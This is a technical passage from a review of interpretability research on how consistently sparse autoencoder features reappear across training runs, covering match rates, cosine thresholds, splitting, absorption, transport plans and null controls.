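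Paulo and Belrose then varied the training, and other studies help to interpret the results:

- **Width.** Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of matched features. A synthetic test by Song and colleagues suggests one reason. They gave SAEs 160 features to represent 80 true directions. The learned features matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched those of other runs with only 0.77. Several learned features could represent each true direction about equally well, and the runs differed in which ones they had.
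- **Active features.** Allowing more active features per token also lowered the overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same on GPT-2. When they raised the number from 32 to 80, the share of features that reappeared in nearly every run fell from 62% to 50%.
- **Training time.** Because longer training raises the overlap, a match rate partly measures the training budget. Li found that the share of features with a decoder cosine above 0.9 rose during training to about 20%, after 200 million token vectors. SAEs of the same size that made many passes over just 12,288 distinct vectors shared almost nothing. But there seems to be a limit. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.
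- **Architecture.** On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs had more overlap than TopK SAEs. So did Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.
- **Layer.** The overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and lower in the earliest layers and the last one.

### What a threshold of 0.7 means

Two feature directions that just pass a cosine threshold of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so projecting one onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length. Match rates can change greatly with the threshold. Ghosh and colleagues compared an SAE trained on 50 million tokens from Qwen3-8B with one trained on 500 million. By the strict rule, 73% of features matched at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

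Written explanations give some support for a cutoff around 0.7. Song and colleagues had a language model explain the features in each pair and rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 4.1 for those between 0.34 and 0.58. In one pair from a lower range, the first feature responded to forms of "to be" and the second to the auxiliary verb "have".

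A decoder cosine threshold of 0.7 is better suited to listing recurring directions than to averaging attributions. Even if two features have identical activations, Li's layer error is 2 − 2c for a decoder cosine of c, so his tolerance of 0.25 requires c to be at least 0.875.

### Scores for a whole dictionary

Song and colleagues summarise the agreement between two runs by the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For dictionaries with m features each,

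PW-MCC = (1/m) × the largest possible sum of |dⱼ · dₖ| over a complete one-to-one matching

The mean matched cosine is the average absolute cosine between matched features. For the three-feature example it is 2.60/3 = 0.87. The mean maximum cosine averages each feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour in the other run, which gives 0.90 for P's features and 0.88 for Q's. It can't be lower than the mean matched cosine if both use the same sign convention, because no partner is more similar than the nearest neighbour. The match rate is the share of features whose cosine with their partner passes the threshold.

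The same mean cosine can come with very different match rates, so it is useful to report both. If every pair has a cosine of 0.65, the mean is 0.65 and the match rate at a threshold of 0.7 is zero. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest 0.3, the mean is still 0.65 but the match rate is 50%. The second case is far more useful for pooling, since half the dictionary can be averaged. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports the mean along with the shares of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

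A single score also hides differences between common and rare features. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity between matched features was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest.

A similarity score is easier to interpret alongside the score unrelated dictionaries would get. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares every stability score with that of random dictionaries. With little training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of this baseline. For 32,768 random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the nearest neighbour has an average cosine of only about 0.15. Chance agreement is much higher in few dimensions. Song and colleagues' smallest synthetic test has 16 directions in 8 dimensions, where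 matched features from random dictionaries would have a mean absolute cosine of roughly 0.6. The ReLU SAE scored 0.63 against the true directions, so it had recovered very little, while the TopK SAE scored 0.97.

### Are TopK SAEs more consistent or less?

Studies disagree about whether TopK SAEs are more consistent than ReLU SAEs.

| Study | Model | Measure | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | PW-MCC | 0.82 | 0.47 |
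| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | PW-MCC | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Features that reappear in at least 95% of other runs | 52% | 81% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Strict match rate, 50 million against 500 million tokens | 29% (BatchTopK) | 47% |

(BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens instead of the number for each token.)

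The measure only partly explains the high TopK scores. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, 83% of the matched pairs had a decoder cosine above 0.58, so those dictionaries probably agreed more than the ones in which Paulo and Belrose found 42% shared features. Song and colleagues' settings favoured agreement, since Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries and fewer active features both raise the overlap. Song and colleagues used 16,384 features instead of 32,768, and for each architecture they chose the sparsity setting with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia-160M this was 20 active features, the smallest number they tried. The two studies also used different layers and different places within the layer.

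Dead features probably explain much of the low ReLU scores. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE for Pythia-160M had many matched pairs with cosines near zero, which they link to dead features. If 45% of features were dead and had an average cosine of 0.1, and the rest averaged 0.78, the PW-MCC would be 0.47. Gerasimov and colleagues gave inactive features an extra training signal, and only 0.3% of the features in their ReLU SAE almost never reappeared.

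Gerasimov and colleagues' results are the most informative for choosing an architecture, because they also include reconstruction. With about the same number of active features, their ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance and their TopK SAE explained 89%. It is fairer to compare a ReLU SAE with 91 active features to a TopK SAE with 32, since both explained about 86%. The ReLU SAE was still more consistent, with 76% of its features reappearing in nearly every run, compared with 62% for the TopK SAE. But it used almost three times as many features per token, which makes each attribution longer and harder to read.

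### When encoder and decoder matchings must agree

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about two SAEs, one trained on a full data set and the other on a random fraction of it. It has four assumptions:

- Both runs have the same architecture, preprocessing and expected loss.
- As the data grow, the average loss on each sample approaches the expected loss, uniformly over all possible weights.
- Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss on its sample.
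- All dictionaries that minimise the expected loss have the same encoder and decoder directions up to one common reordering, and any dictionary that differs from them by a given amount has a loss higher by at least some fixed margin.

Under these assumptions, the distances between the two runs' encoders and between their decoders, after the best reordering, tend to zero as the data grow. For each run, let a be the largest gap between the sample loss and the expected loss, and let η be the amount by which its final sample loss exceeds the lowest possible sample loss. The run's expected loss is then at most 2a + η above the minimum. By the fourth assumption, any dictionary at least ε away from the best one has an expected loss at least some Δ(ε) > 0 above the minimum. Once 2a + η falls below Δ(ε), the run must therefore be within ε of the best dictionary. If this holds for both runs, they are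 within 2ε of each other.

A corollary shows that the probability of the encoder and decoder matchings being identical then tends to one, under two additional conditions. Each feature's encoder and decoder directions must have the same index at the optimum, and the best matching must beat every other by a fixed margin.

A similarity threshold is needed even when the matchings agree, because with limited data they can agree on partners that are not very similar. For a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, the matchings gave the same partner in the 500-million-token SAE for 67% of features, but only 2% had both cosines above 0.7. At 50 million tokens, the matchings agreed for 83% of features, while the strict match rate was 29%. In one pair from a ReLU SAE, both matchings agreed and the average cosine was between 0.4 and 0.6, yet one feature responded to medical words and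 the other to mathematical expressions and code.

The theorem's fourth assumption is that there is only one best dictionary, so the theorem can't settle whether different seeds converge. The plateau at 10 billion tokens suggests that more data would not be enough to make them converge. Either training stops at different local optima, which violates the third assumption, or several dictionaries are equally good, which violates the fourth. The experiments also provide little evidence about seeds, because two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same feature number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs shared their starting weights.

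### Matching more than two runs

The simplest extension is to choose one run as an anchor and match every other run to it. Gerasimov and colleagues use this to define a score for each feature. For anchor feature i and N other runs,

reappearance rate = (number of other runs with a feature whose decoder cosine with i is at least 0.7) / N

For their 96 GPT-2 runs, N was 95 and the average rate was about 0.75. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

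If the seeds are independent, the number of reappearances follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the rate is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true probability of reappearing in a run and N is the number of other runs. For p = 0.5, this is 0.05 with 95 other runs and 0.18 with eight. A feature with a true probability of 30% would be missing from all eight about 6% of the time. A small number of runs is therefore enough to identify features that recur often, but not to establish that a feature is unique to its seed. Song and colleagues found two or three runs sufficient for a stable PW-MCC, but that score averages over thousands of features.

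Matching every run to one anchor run takes little compute, but it omits any concept missing from the anchor. Matching all pairs of runs avoids this, but 96 runs would require 4,560 matchings instead of 95. Paulo and Belrose matched all 36 pairs of nine runs and calculated the share of a run's features that had no counterpart in any other run. This share fell slowly as they added runs, to about 35% with nine. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero, so some features might have no counterpart however many runs are added.

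The pairwise scores are not independent, because each run appears in several pairs. The 36 scores from nine runs reflect only nine separate trainings, so a confidence interval should be computed by resampling the runs.

### Pairwise matches need not compose

Feature a can match b, and b can match c, without a matching c. If a and c each have a cosine of 0.7 with b, each is about 46 degrees from b, so a and c can be perpendicular. To guarantee a cosine of at least 0.7 between a and c, both must have a cosine of at least 0.92 with b.

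One-to-one matching doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three runs each represent the same plane with three features, spaced 120 degrees apart:

| Run | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 120° | 240° |
| B | 40° | 160° | 280° |
| C | 80° | 200° | 320° |

Each run can reconstruct any vector in the plane with non-negative activations, so none is better at reconstruction. The Hungarian algorithm matches A1 to B1 and B1 to C1, each at an angle of 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.77). But it matches A1 directly to C3, which is 40 degrees away, rather than to C1, which is 80 degrees away. The features in every matched pair are mutual nearest neighbours and pass the threshold, but following the matches from A1 to B1 to C1 and back to run A ends at A2.

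Using an anchor run hides this inconsistency but doesn't remove it. A1 is grouped with B1 and C3 if run A is the anchor, but with B1 and C1 if run B is the anchor, so its pooled attribution would depend on an arbitrary choice. Such inconsistencies may well occur in real SAEs, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that rarely reappear lie in similar subspaces across runs.

The alternative is to pool the features of all runs and cluster them. If we link every pair with a cosine of at least 0.7, the nine features form a ring and end up in a single cluster. We can at least detect this problem, because a cluster with several features from the same run can't be a one-to-one match. Gerasimov and colleagues instead remove duplicates greedily, in effect going through the pool and dropping each feature that is too similar to one already kept. For the ring, this leaves three features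 if run A comes first, but four if we take the features in order of angle.

Other fields have faced the same problem. Independent component analysis, which separates a recording into source signals, can give different components from different random starts. The Icasso software runs the analysis many times, clusters all the components by absolute correlation, and scores each cluster by its average internal similarity minus its average similarity to components outside it. It then represents each cluster by its most central member. Consensus non-negative matrix factorisation, which biologists use to find patterns of gene activity, first discards components that are far from their nearest neighbours, then clusters the rest and takes the median of each cluster. For pooled attributions, the most central member is more convenient than the median, because a median direction has no encoder and so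 no activations of its own.

Computer vision researchers use a stricter method, called cycle-consistent matching, to match points across many photographs. It chooses all the pairings together by giving every point a label from one common list. Two points match exactly when they have the same label, so matching from A to B to C always gives the same result as matching directly from A to C. Applied to the nine features, this method could group A1 with B1 and C1 even though A1 and C1 are dissimilar, with a cosine of only 0.17.

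A cautious rule for averaging is to accept a group only if it has at most one feature from each run and every pair in it passes the threshold, including pairs that don't include an anchor. Under this rule, the ring yields no group that spans all three runs. Features that fail the rule need a comparison that can match one feature to several, or one that compares whole subspaces.

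## Matching features that have split, been absorbed or come from dictionaries of different sizes

A one-to-one matching cannot show that two features in one run together represent what a single feature represents in another. Splitting, absorption and unequal dictionary sizes all produce such cases.

Suppose a feature splits, so that run A has one weekday feature and run B has seven features with the same direction, one for each day, all equally common and equally strong. If a fragment carries a share f of the original feature's average squared activation, the activation similarity between the two is √f. Each day therefore scores √(1/7) = 0.38 against "weekday", and a threshold of 0.7 rejects all seven. Two equal fragments would just pass at 0.71, while three would fail at 0.58. With a low enough threshold, the matching keeps one day, say Monday, and leaves the other six without a partner.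 An average over the matched pair is then accurate for Monday but understates "weekday" on the other six days.

Absorption is harder to notice because the pair usually still passes the matching threshold. If a specific feature takes over a share φ of the general feature's squared activation, the general feature and its incomplete counterpart have an activation similarity of √(1 − φ). This stays above 0.7 until φ reaches 51%, and the decoder cosine can be 1 throughout. In Li's Pythia-70M runs, when a feature with a counterpart in another seed (decoder cosine of at least 0.9) was active, the counterpart was inactive at the same token in 16% of cases. Absorption need not be the cause, because a TopK rule also zeroes features whose scores fall just short of the cutoff.

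One-to-one matching between dictionaries of different sizes always leaves some features of the larger one unmatched. If one dictionary has 2,048 features and the other 16,384, at least 14,336 features go unmatched, and the larger dictionary's match rate can't exceed 12.5%, even if every feature of the smaller one has a perfect match.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers first saw feature splitting in individual examples. One SAE had a single feature for base64 text (binary data written as ordinary characters), and a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. But larger dictionaries also contained features with no apparent counterpart in smaller ones, such as features for particular chemical elements. It was unclear how many of the extra features came from splitting and how many were new.

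Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, tested this by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. Adding a feature means adding its contribution zⱼdⱼ to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the squared error falls, the smaller SAE lacked that information. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and the combined reconstruction counts it twice. For two SAEs on GPT-2 with 768 and 1,536 features, the results depended strongly on the decoder cosine between the added feature and its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE:

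| Cosine with nearest neighbour | Features added | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| More than 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

A low cosine was a reliable sign that a feature added new information, since 96% of low-cosine features reduced the error. One such feature responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbour, at a cosine of 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". Almost a third of the high-cosine features also reduced the error, so a high cosine was a less reliable sign that a feature's apparent counterpart covered everything it did.

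In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to eight GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features and two public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They also linked every pair of features whose decoder cosine similarity exceeded a threshold, and swapped each connected group as a unit, removing its members from the smaller SAE and inserting its members from the larger one. They moved in stages from 768 features to 12,288 by adding the new features and then swapping the groups. Both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average.

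A connected group is the simplest match that allows several features on each side, but its quality depends on the threshold. Bussmann and Leask called their threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues chose 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs after exploring the data. In the earlier GPT-2 experiment, most individual swaps increased the error, so the two sides of a group were not always equivalent.

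Weekday features are an example of how a group can miss a split. Bussmann and Leask found one weekday feature in an SAE with 768 features and separate features for single days in one with 49,152. The weekday direction seemed close to the mean of the day directions. If every pair of day directions has cosine c, their mean has cosine √((1 + 6c)/7) with each of them. This reaches the 0.7 needed for a link only if c is at least about 0.4, so a split into less similar features leaves no links at all.

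### Features made of other features

Groups can also grow too large. Leask and colleagues describe a small SAE with six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes, and a larger SAE with nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. The larger SAE is sparser because a blue square activates one feature instead of two. Its "blue square" feature is the sum of two features in the smaller SAE rather than a fragment of one.

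If the six original directions are perpendicular, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". At a threshold of 0.7, "blue square" links "blue" to "square", "red square" links "square" to "red", and so on until all fifteen features form one group. The group is a correct match, but it shows only that both dictionaries represent coloured shapes.

To test whether real features are sums of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs. A meta-SAE learns to express each decoder direction of an existing SAE as a sparse sum of new directions. One meta-SAE decomposed a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts often resembled features of smaller SAEs, which suggests that many features of a large SAE correspond to combinations of features in a small one.

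Leask and colleagues concluded that making SAEs larger is unlikely to produce one definitive list of features, and recommended choosing the size to suit the task. The same applies to pooling interpretations across runs. The largest run can't serve as a neutral reference, because its features may combine what the smaller runs represent separately.

### How to detect absorption

Chanin and colleagues detected absorption with a task whose right answers are known, naming the first letter of a word. They gave the model a few solved examples, followed by a new word, and examined the layer's vector at that word. For the word "short" in a Gemma-2-2B SAE, the procedure was as follows:

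1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's own vectors, to recognise words that start with S. Its weights give a direction for the concept that doesn't depend on any SAE.
2. Find the feature whose encoder row is closest to the probe's direction. This is the SAE's main feature for the letter.
3. Look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which the main feature is silent.
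4. On such a word, set each active feature to zero in turn and measure the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25.
5. Check whether a feature with an unusually large effect also has a component along the probe's direction. If removing that component removes the effect, the feature has absorbed the concept.

Another test for splitting is to train a classifier that may use only the best k features, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If its accuracy jumps when one more feature becomes available, the concept has probably split. For words starting with L, accuracy jumped clearly between one feature and two, which fits the separate features for capital and lowercase letters.

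Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption is therefore widespread across SAEs, but these results don't show what share of a typical dictionary it affects. Spelling is also a favourable case for absorption, which needs one concept to imply another, because every word implies its first letter.

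A synthetic experiment supports that explanation. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data with four perpendicular true directions, one active on 25% of samples and the others on 5% each. When the directions were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer directions appeared only together with the common one, the SAE absorbed it. The absorbed share was then 5/25, or 20%. The common feature would therefore still have an activation similarity of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 with its counterpart in a run that had learned it correctly, which is high enough for a matching procedure to accept the pair.

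The probe requires labels, which most features don't have. With two runs, one can look for absorption without labels. One collects the inputs on which a feature is active and its partner is inactive, then checks whether another feature from the partner's run is consistently active on those inputs. In the running example, A1 is active and B2 inactive on exactly the dog texts, and B3 is active on all of them. If both runs absorb the same concept in the same way, this method won't reveal the absorption.

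### Whether absorption explains the disagreement between seeds

Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is not the main reason why seeds disagree. If it were, settings that increase absorption in an earlier benchmark should reduce the overlap between their runs. But longer training increases both absorption and overlap. Allowing more active features per token reduces absorption, because there is less pressure to save an active feature, but it also reduces overlap. Only dictionary size moves the two in opposite directions, as the absorption explanation predicts.

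This evidence is indirect. Training time changes the whole dictionary, so two runs could come to share most features while absorption grows in a few. Paulo and Belrose also took the absorption trends from SAEs other than their own.

Their strict match also barely detects absorption. In the running example, A1–B2 and A2–B3 both pass, each with one cosine of 1 and one of 0.71, just above the threshold, and the Monday features match perfectly. The strict match rate is therefore 100%, even though B2 does not fire on dogs and B3 represents two features.

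How much absorption changes a feature's decoder direction depends on how strong the general feature is. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the general feature's activation is c times the specific feature's wherever both occur, the specific feature and the one that absorbs the general content have a decoder cosine of 1/√(1 + c²). This falls below 0.7 only when c exceeds 1.02. In Chanin and colleagues' example, the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, so the absorbed content barely changed the feature's direction.

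So Paulo and Belrose are probably right that most of their unmatched features have another cause. But for the same reason, a high match rate is poor evidence that two runs agree about when their general features are active.

### Sharing out a feature's weight with a transport plan

A transport plan replaces the list of pairs with a table of fractions. The name comes from the problem of moving goods from factories to shops at the lowest total cost. Suvorikova and colleagues treat one run's features as the factories and the other's as the shops.

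The goods are activation energy. With decoder directions of length one, the weight of feature j is

wⱼ = 𝔼[zⱼ²]

which is the average squared length of its contribution to the reconstruction. Dividing by the total for the run gives shares aⱼ for the first run and bₖ for the second, each set adding up to 1. The cost of moving weight from j to k is

cⱼₖ = 2(1 − activation similarity of j and k)

so it ranges from 0 for features with proportional activations to 2 for features that are never active together. The plan P has one row for each feature of the first run and one column for each feature of the second. Its entries can't be negative, row j must add up to aⱼ, and column k must add up to bₖ. Among all such tables, the method chooses the one that minimises

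Σ cⱼₖPⱼₖ + ε Σ Pⱼₖ log(Pⱼₖ / (aⱼbₖ))

The first sum is the transport cost. The second is an entropy penalty, which is zero when every feature spreads its weight over the other run's features in proportion to bₖ, regardless of the costs. A larger ε moves the plan closer to this uninformative one. The penalty also makes the solution unique and easy to compute with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which starts with the entries aⱼbₖ exp(−cⱼₖ/ε) and alternately rescales the rows and columns until they have the required sums.

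One-to-one matching is a special case. If both dictionaries have the same size, all features have equal weight and ε is zero, the Hungarian algorithm finds an optimal plan.

We can compute the plan by hand for the running example. Take four equally common animal inputs, one of them a dog. A1 has activation 1 on all four, so its weight is 1. A2 is active only on the dog, so its weight is 1/4. B2 has activation 1 on the three other animals and weight 3/4, and B3 has activation √2 on the dog and weight 2/4. Each run's total is 1.25, which gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 for run A and 0.6 and 0.4 for run B. (The Monday features have no weight on these inputs.)

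| | B2 (share 0.6) | B3 (share 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (share 0.8) | similarity 0.87, cost 0.27 | similarity 0.5, cost 1 |
| A2 (share 0.2) | similarity 0, cost 2 | similarity 1, cost 0 |

The row and column sums leave only one free choice, the amount t that A2 sends to B2. The table must be [[0.6 − t, 0.2 + t], [t, 0.2 − t]], and without the entropy penalty its cost is 0.36 + 2.73t. The cheapest option is t = 0, so the plan is

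P = [[0.6, 0.2], [0, 0.2]]

A1 sends 0.2 of its 0.8, or 25%, to B3. This equals the share of "animal" that run B has absorbed, since one animal in four is a dog. B3 also correctly receives half of its weight from A1 and half from A2.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, as ε approaches zero, the plan recovers the absorbed share whenever the two activations are proportional on the shared inputs. If one feature splits into several with the same direction whose activations never overlap, each receives its share of the original weight. The weekday feature would send one seventh of its weight to each day. Both results apply to the affected features in isolation, but in a full dictionary every other feature competes for the same weight.

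The 25% is an average over inputs. B3 carries all of A1's content on the dog text and none on the other three. Suppose we use the plan to convert run A's attributions into run B's for the earlier output, which adds twice the g component to the s component. Over the four inputs, A1's attribution averages 2 and A2's averages 0.25. The plan assigns 1.5 to B2 and 0.75 to B3, which are run B's true averages. For the dog text alone, the plan assigns 1.5 to each, but the true values are 0 for B2 and 3 for B3.

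The fractions can be lopsided in real SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues compared two runs on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, using stories about families, with ε = 0.1. Feature 21 of one run and feature 13 of the other both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of feature 21's weight to feature 13, but this made up only 54.76% of feature 13's weight. Feature 13 seems to be broader, since family words accounted for 54% of its energy, compared with 81% of feature 21's. A one-to-one matching would probably pair the two features and lose this asymmetry.

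### What the fractions depend on

The choice of ε can greatly change the result. With 64 features per run on TinyStories-1M, a feature's weight was spread over the equivalent of about 3 partners at ε = 0.03, 6 at 0.1 and 24 at 0.3. Comparing a run with itself is a useful check, because each feature should keep all its weight. At ε = 0.1, features kept an average of 99.8% of their weight in the TinyStories-1M runs, 73% to 81% in runs on GPT-2 and the larger TinyStories-33M, and only 28% to 29% in runs on Pythia-160M. So in the Pythia runs, a feature with a quarter of its weight elsewhere may not have split.

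Reducing ε sharpens the plan but makes it more sensitive to errors in the costs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if no cost is wrong by more than δ, the error in the weight assigned to any fixed set of pairs is at most δ/ε. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, up to 10% of the total weight could move to different pairs.

The transport plan also depends on the text. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared animal stories with family stories, 91 of 120 tested fractions showed statistically significant changes on TinyStories-1M, as did 55 to 73 of 120 on the larger models. Yet the total transport cost differed between the topics by less than 3% in every model. A plan should therefore come from the kind of text whose attributions will be pooled, and its individual rows matter more than the total cost.

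Energy weighting is another reason to look at individual rows, because the features that explain a particular answer may hardly affect the total. In the GPT-2 runs, 6 to 11 features held half of the total energy, and in TinyStories-33M 2 or 3 did. These features were active in most documents, often on punctuation and common function words.

Because the row sums are fixed, all of a feature's weight must be assigned, even if the feature has no real counterpart. One remedy is to count only the weight assigned to partners above a similarity threshold. But a threshold of 0.7 would discard the weekday split, because each day has a similarity of only 0.38. Suvorikova and colleagues also analyse a version that penalises departures from the required sums instead of forbidding them, so some weight can stay unassigned.

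This interpretation doesn't hold for other costs either. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case in which the general concept raises the output, the specific one lowers it, and the feature that absorbs both raises it. If the cost includes causal similarity, the specific feature and the absorbing one count as opposites. When a quarter of the general feature's weight is absorbed, the optimal plan sends all of the specific feature's weight to the remaining general feature, although the two are never active together. Causal costs may still be right for comparing effects, but the resulting fractions don't measure absorption.

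Nothing in the definition requires dictionaries of equal size, but the experiments compared only runs of the same size.

### Rewriting features as sums

Li fits a sparse map that approximates each decoder direction of run A as a weighted sum of a few decoder directions of run B. In matrix form, D_A ≈ D_B M, where each column of M contains the weights for one feature of run A. He fits the encoder rows separately in the same way. Unlike a meta-SAE, which learns its own building blocks, a sparse map has to use the other run's features.

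Li sets all vectors to length one and fits each feature of run A with a greedy search:

1. Choose the vector of run B that has the largest positive dot product with whatever part of the feature is still unexplained.
2. Refit the weights of all the vectors chosen so far by least squares, without allowing negative weights.
3. Stop when the length of the unexplained part is at most 0.436, when 32 vectors are in use, or when no further vector helps.

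The tolerance of 0.436 is √(1 − 0.9²), the length of the residual, relative to the feature's length, after fitting the feature with a single vector at a cosine of 0.9. A successful fit therefore explains at least 81% of the feature's squared length.

Li applied this to six seeds on Pythia-70M, with 16,384 features per run, fitting decoder directions at one layer and encoder rows at the next:

| Vectors needed | Decoder directions | Encoder rows |
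|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 2 to 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 to 32 | 36% | 8% |
| Tolerance never met | 29% | 76% |

(The encoder column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The sums recover many decoder directions that have no close single counterpart. To check whether a search that can combine up to 32 of 16,384 vectors would fit any direction, Li rotated the other run's vectors at random, which preserves the angles between them but destroys their relation to run A. After the rotation, essentially no decoder direction met the tolerance.

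Still, a fit with many vectors is hard to interpret. Half of the fitted decoder directions needed at least five vectors, and the greedy search doesn't guarantee the smallest number. The fit may also not be unique. If run B has "blue", "square" and "blue square", run A's "blue square" can be matched to run B's "blue square" or to the sum of "blue" and "square".

The encoder rows fit much worse, probably because, as Bussmann and Leask point out, an encoder row has to reduce interference from other features as well as detect its own. It therefore depends on the rest of its dictionary. A map that reproduces what a feature adds to the layer may give little information about when the feature is active.

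Li also tested whether such combinations appear only between dictionaries of different sizes. He wrote the features of a 2,048-feature SAE as sums of features from the larger runs. Of the decoder directions that fitted, 85.5% needed two or more vectors, compared with 87.8% between seeds of the same size. Leask and colleagues had found compound features by comparing sizes, but in Li's runs, comparing seeds revealed them about as often.

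In the running example, the map works in only one direction. Run A's decoder directions reproduce run B's exactly, because B2 is a copy of A1 and B3 is 0.71·A1 + 0.71·A2. Run B's directions reproduce A1, but A2 = √2·B3 − B2 has a negative weight. The best non-negative fit to A2 uses B3 alone and leaves a residual of length 0.71, well above the tolerance.

The reverse holds for the encoder rows. A1's row, g, is the sum of B2's row, g − s, and 0.71 times B3's row, √2·s, but run A can't produce g − s without subtracting A2's row. Neither run can therefore express both the encoder rows and the decoder directions of the other with non-negative weights. Transferring a circuit requires both, so absorption can block the transfer in either direction. Fitting the maps in both directions helps identify the affected features, because a feature that fits well one way and badly the other may be involved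 in absorption.

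## Testing whether matched features do the same thing

The Hungarian algorithm pairs every feature of one dictionary with a feature of another, even if the second dictionary is random. High similarity makes a pair more believable, but chance produces some similarity, and two runs that began with the same weights agree more than independent runs would. Features with similar directions can also affect the model differently. Checking for chance and shared starting weights takes little compute. Testing for differences in effect takes many more passes through the model, so it makes sense to do it last.

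### Comparing matches with chance

The easiest check is to run the matching code on SAEs whose correct matches are known. Li used the reordered and rescaled copies of his image-model SAEs for this. The matching recovered the order of every copy, and all 640 sampled pairs had matching effects. A failure here would mean a bug, such as forgetting to normalise the directions. His copies with misplaced encoder rows provide the opposite check, because a good test has to reject their pairs.

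A pair of features passes if removing one changes the model's output in nearly the same way as removing the other (the exact rule is below). Li used three controls to check how often unrelated features would pass.

| Control | What it changes | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The second SAE's decoder directions stay at their random start, and only its encoder and offsets learn | 3,200 in each of three settings | 0 |
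| Gaussian data | The second SAE trains on random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones | 2,560 in each of two settings | 1 |
| Permuted matches | Each feature gets the match of another feature | 1,536 in each of three settings | 0 |

Permuting the matches is the best default because it needs no extra training and changes only which features are paired. The SAEs with random directions differ from the trained ones in other ways too. In one setting, they left 18.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.5% for the trained SAEs, and had about twice as many active features per token. Their pairs might therefore fail partly because the SAEs are worse.

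None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passed, but they come from only 384 sampled features, each with four matches and three permutations. If we count features instead of pairs, the data are compatible with a chance pass rate of up to about 0.8%.

A null control is more informative when the score is continuous and the threshold is lenient. In his Pythia-70M runs, Li used sparse maps to rebuild one seed's attribution graph from another's. The fitted maps reproduced 57% of the graph's squared size. Random maps with the same number of vectors reproduced less than 0.3%, while new maps fitted to randomly rotated vectors still scored 13% because of the flexibility of the fit. The rotated baseline is the fairer comparison because it gives the fitting procedure the same freedom. Comparing only with random maps would make almost all of the 57% look like real correspondence.

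Comparing activations requires a separate null baseline. In these runs, when a feature was active at a token, its close counterpart in another seed was also active there in 84% of cases. After Li shuffled the token positions of the second run, the figure fell to 8%. This is still far above the 0.2% of tokens at which an average feature is active, because frequently active features make up most of the cases and often coincide by chance.

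### Checking that the runs are independent

Agreement well above chance can still come from shared starting weights. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2025) matched features between layers of Gemma 2 using the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all share one seed. Feature 500 at one layer therefore started with the same weights as feature 500 at the next. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the two features may have stayed close throughout training. The matches could still be correct, but the experiment can't show how many would still appear if the SAEs had been trained from separate seeds.

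Feature numbers offer a quick way to detect a shared start. If two dictionaries of m features are independent, each feature has a 1/m chance of matching the feature with its own number. The expected number of such matches is therefore m × 1/m = 1, whatever the size of the dictionary. Dozens of them would be strong evidence that the runs shared their starting weights. (The check doesn't work if someone reordered the features after training.)

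Li measured how shared starting weights affect feature overlap between sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M. Between runs with different seeds, the share of features with a decoder cosine above 0.9 rose to about 20% by the end of training. Between two runs that started with the same weights but saw the data in different orders, the share fell from 100% to 30%.

The shared start made an even larger difference to the encoder. In the pair with a shared start, 26% of encoder rows closely matched a single row from the other run, compared with 12% between separate seeds. Li had only one pair with a shared start, so the exact gap is uncertain.

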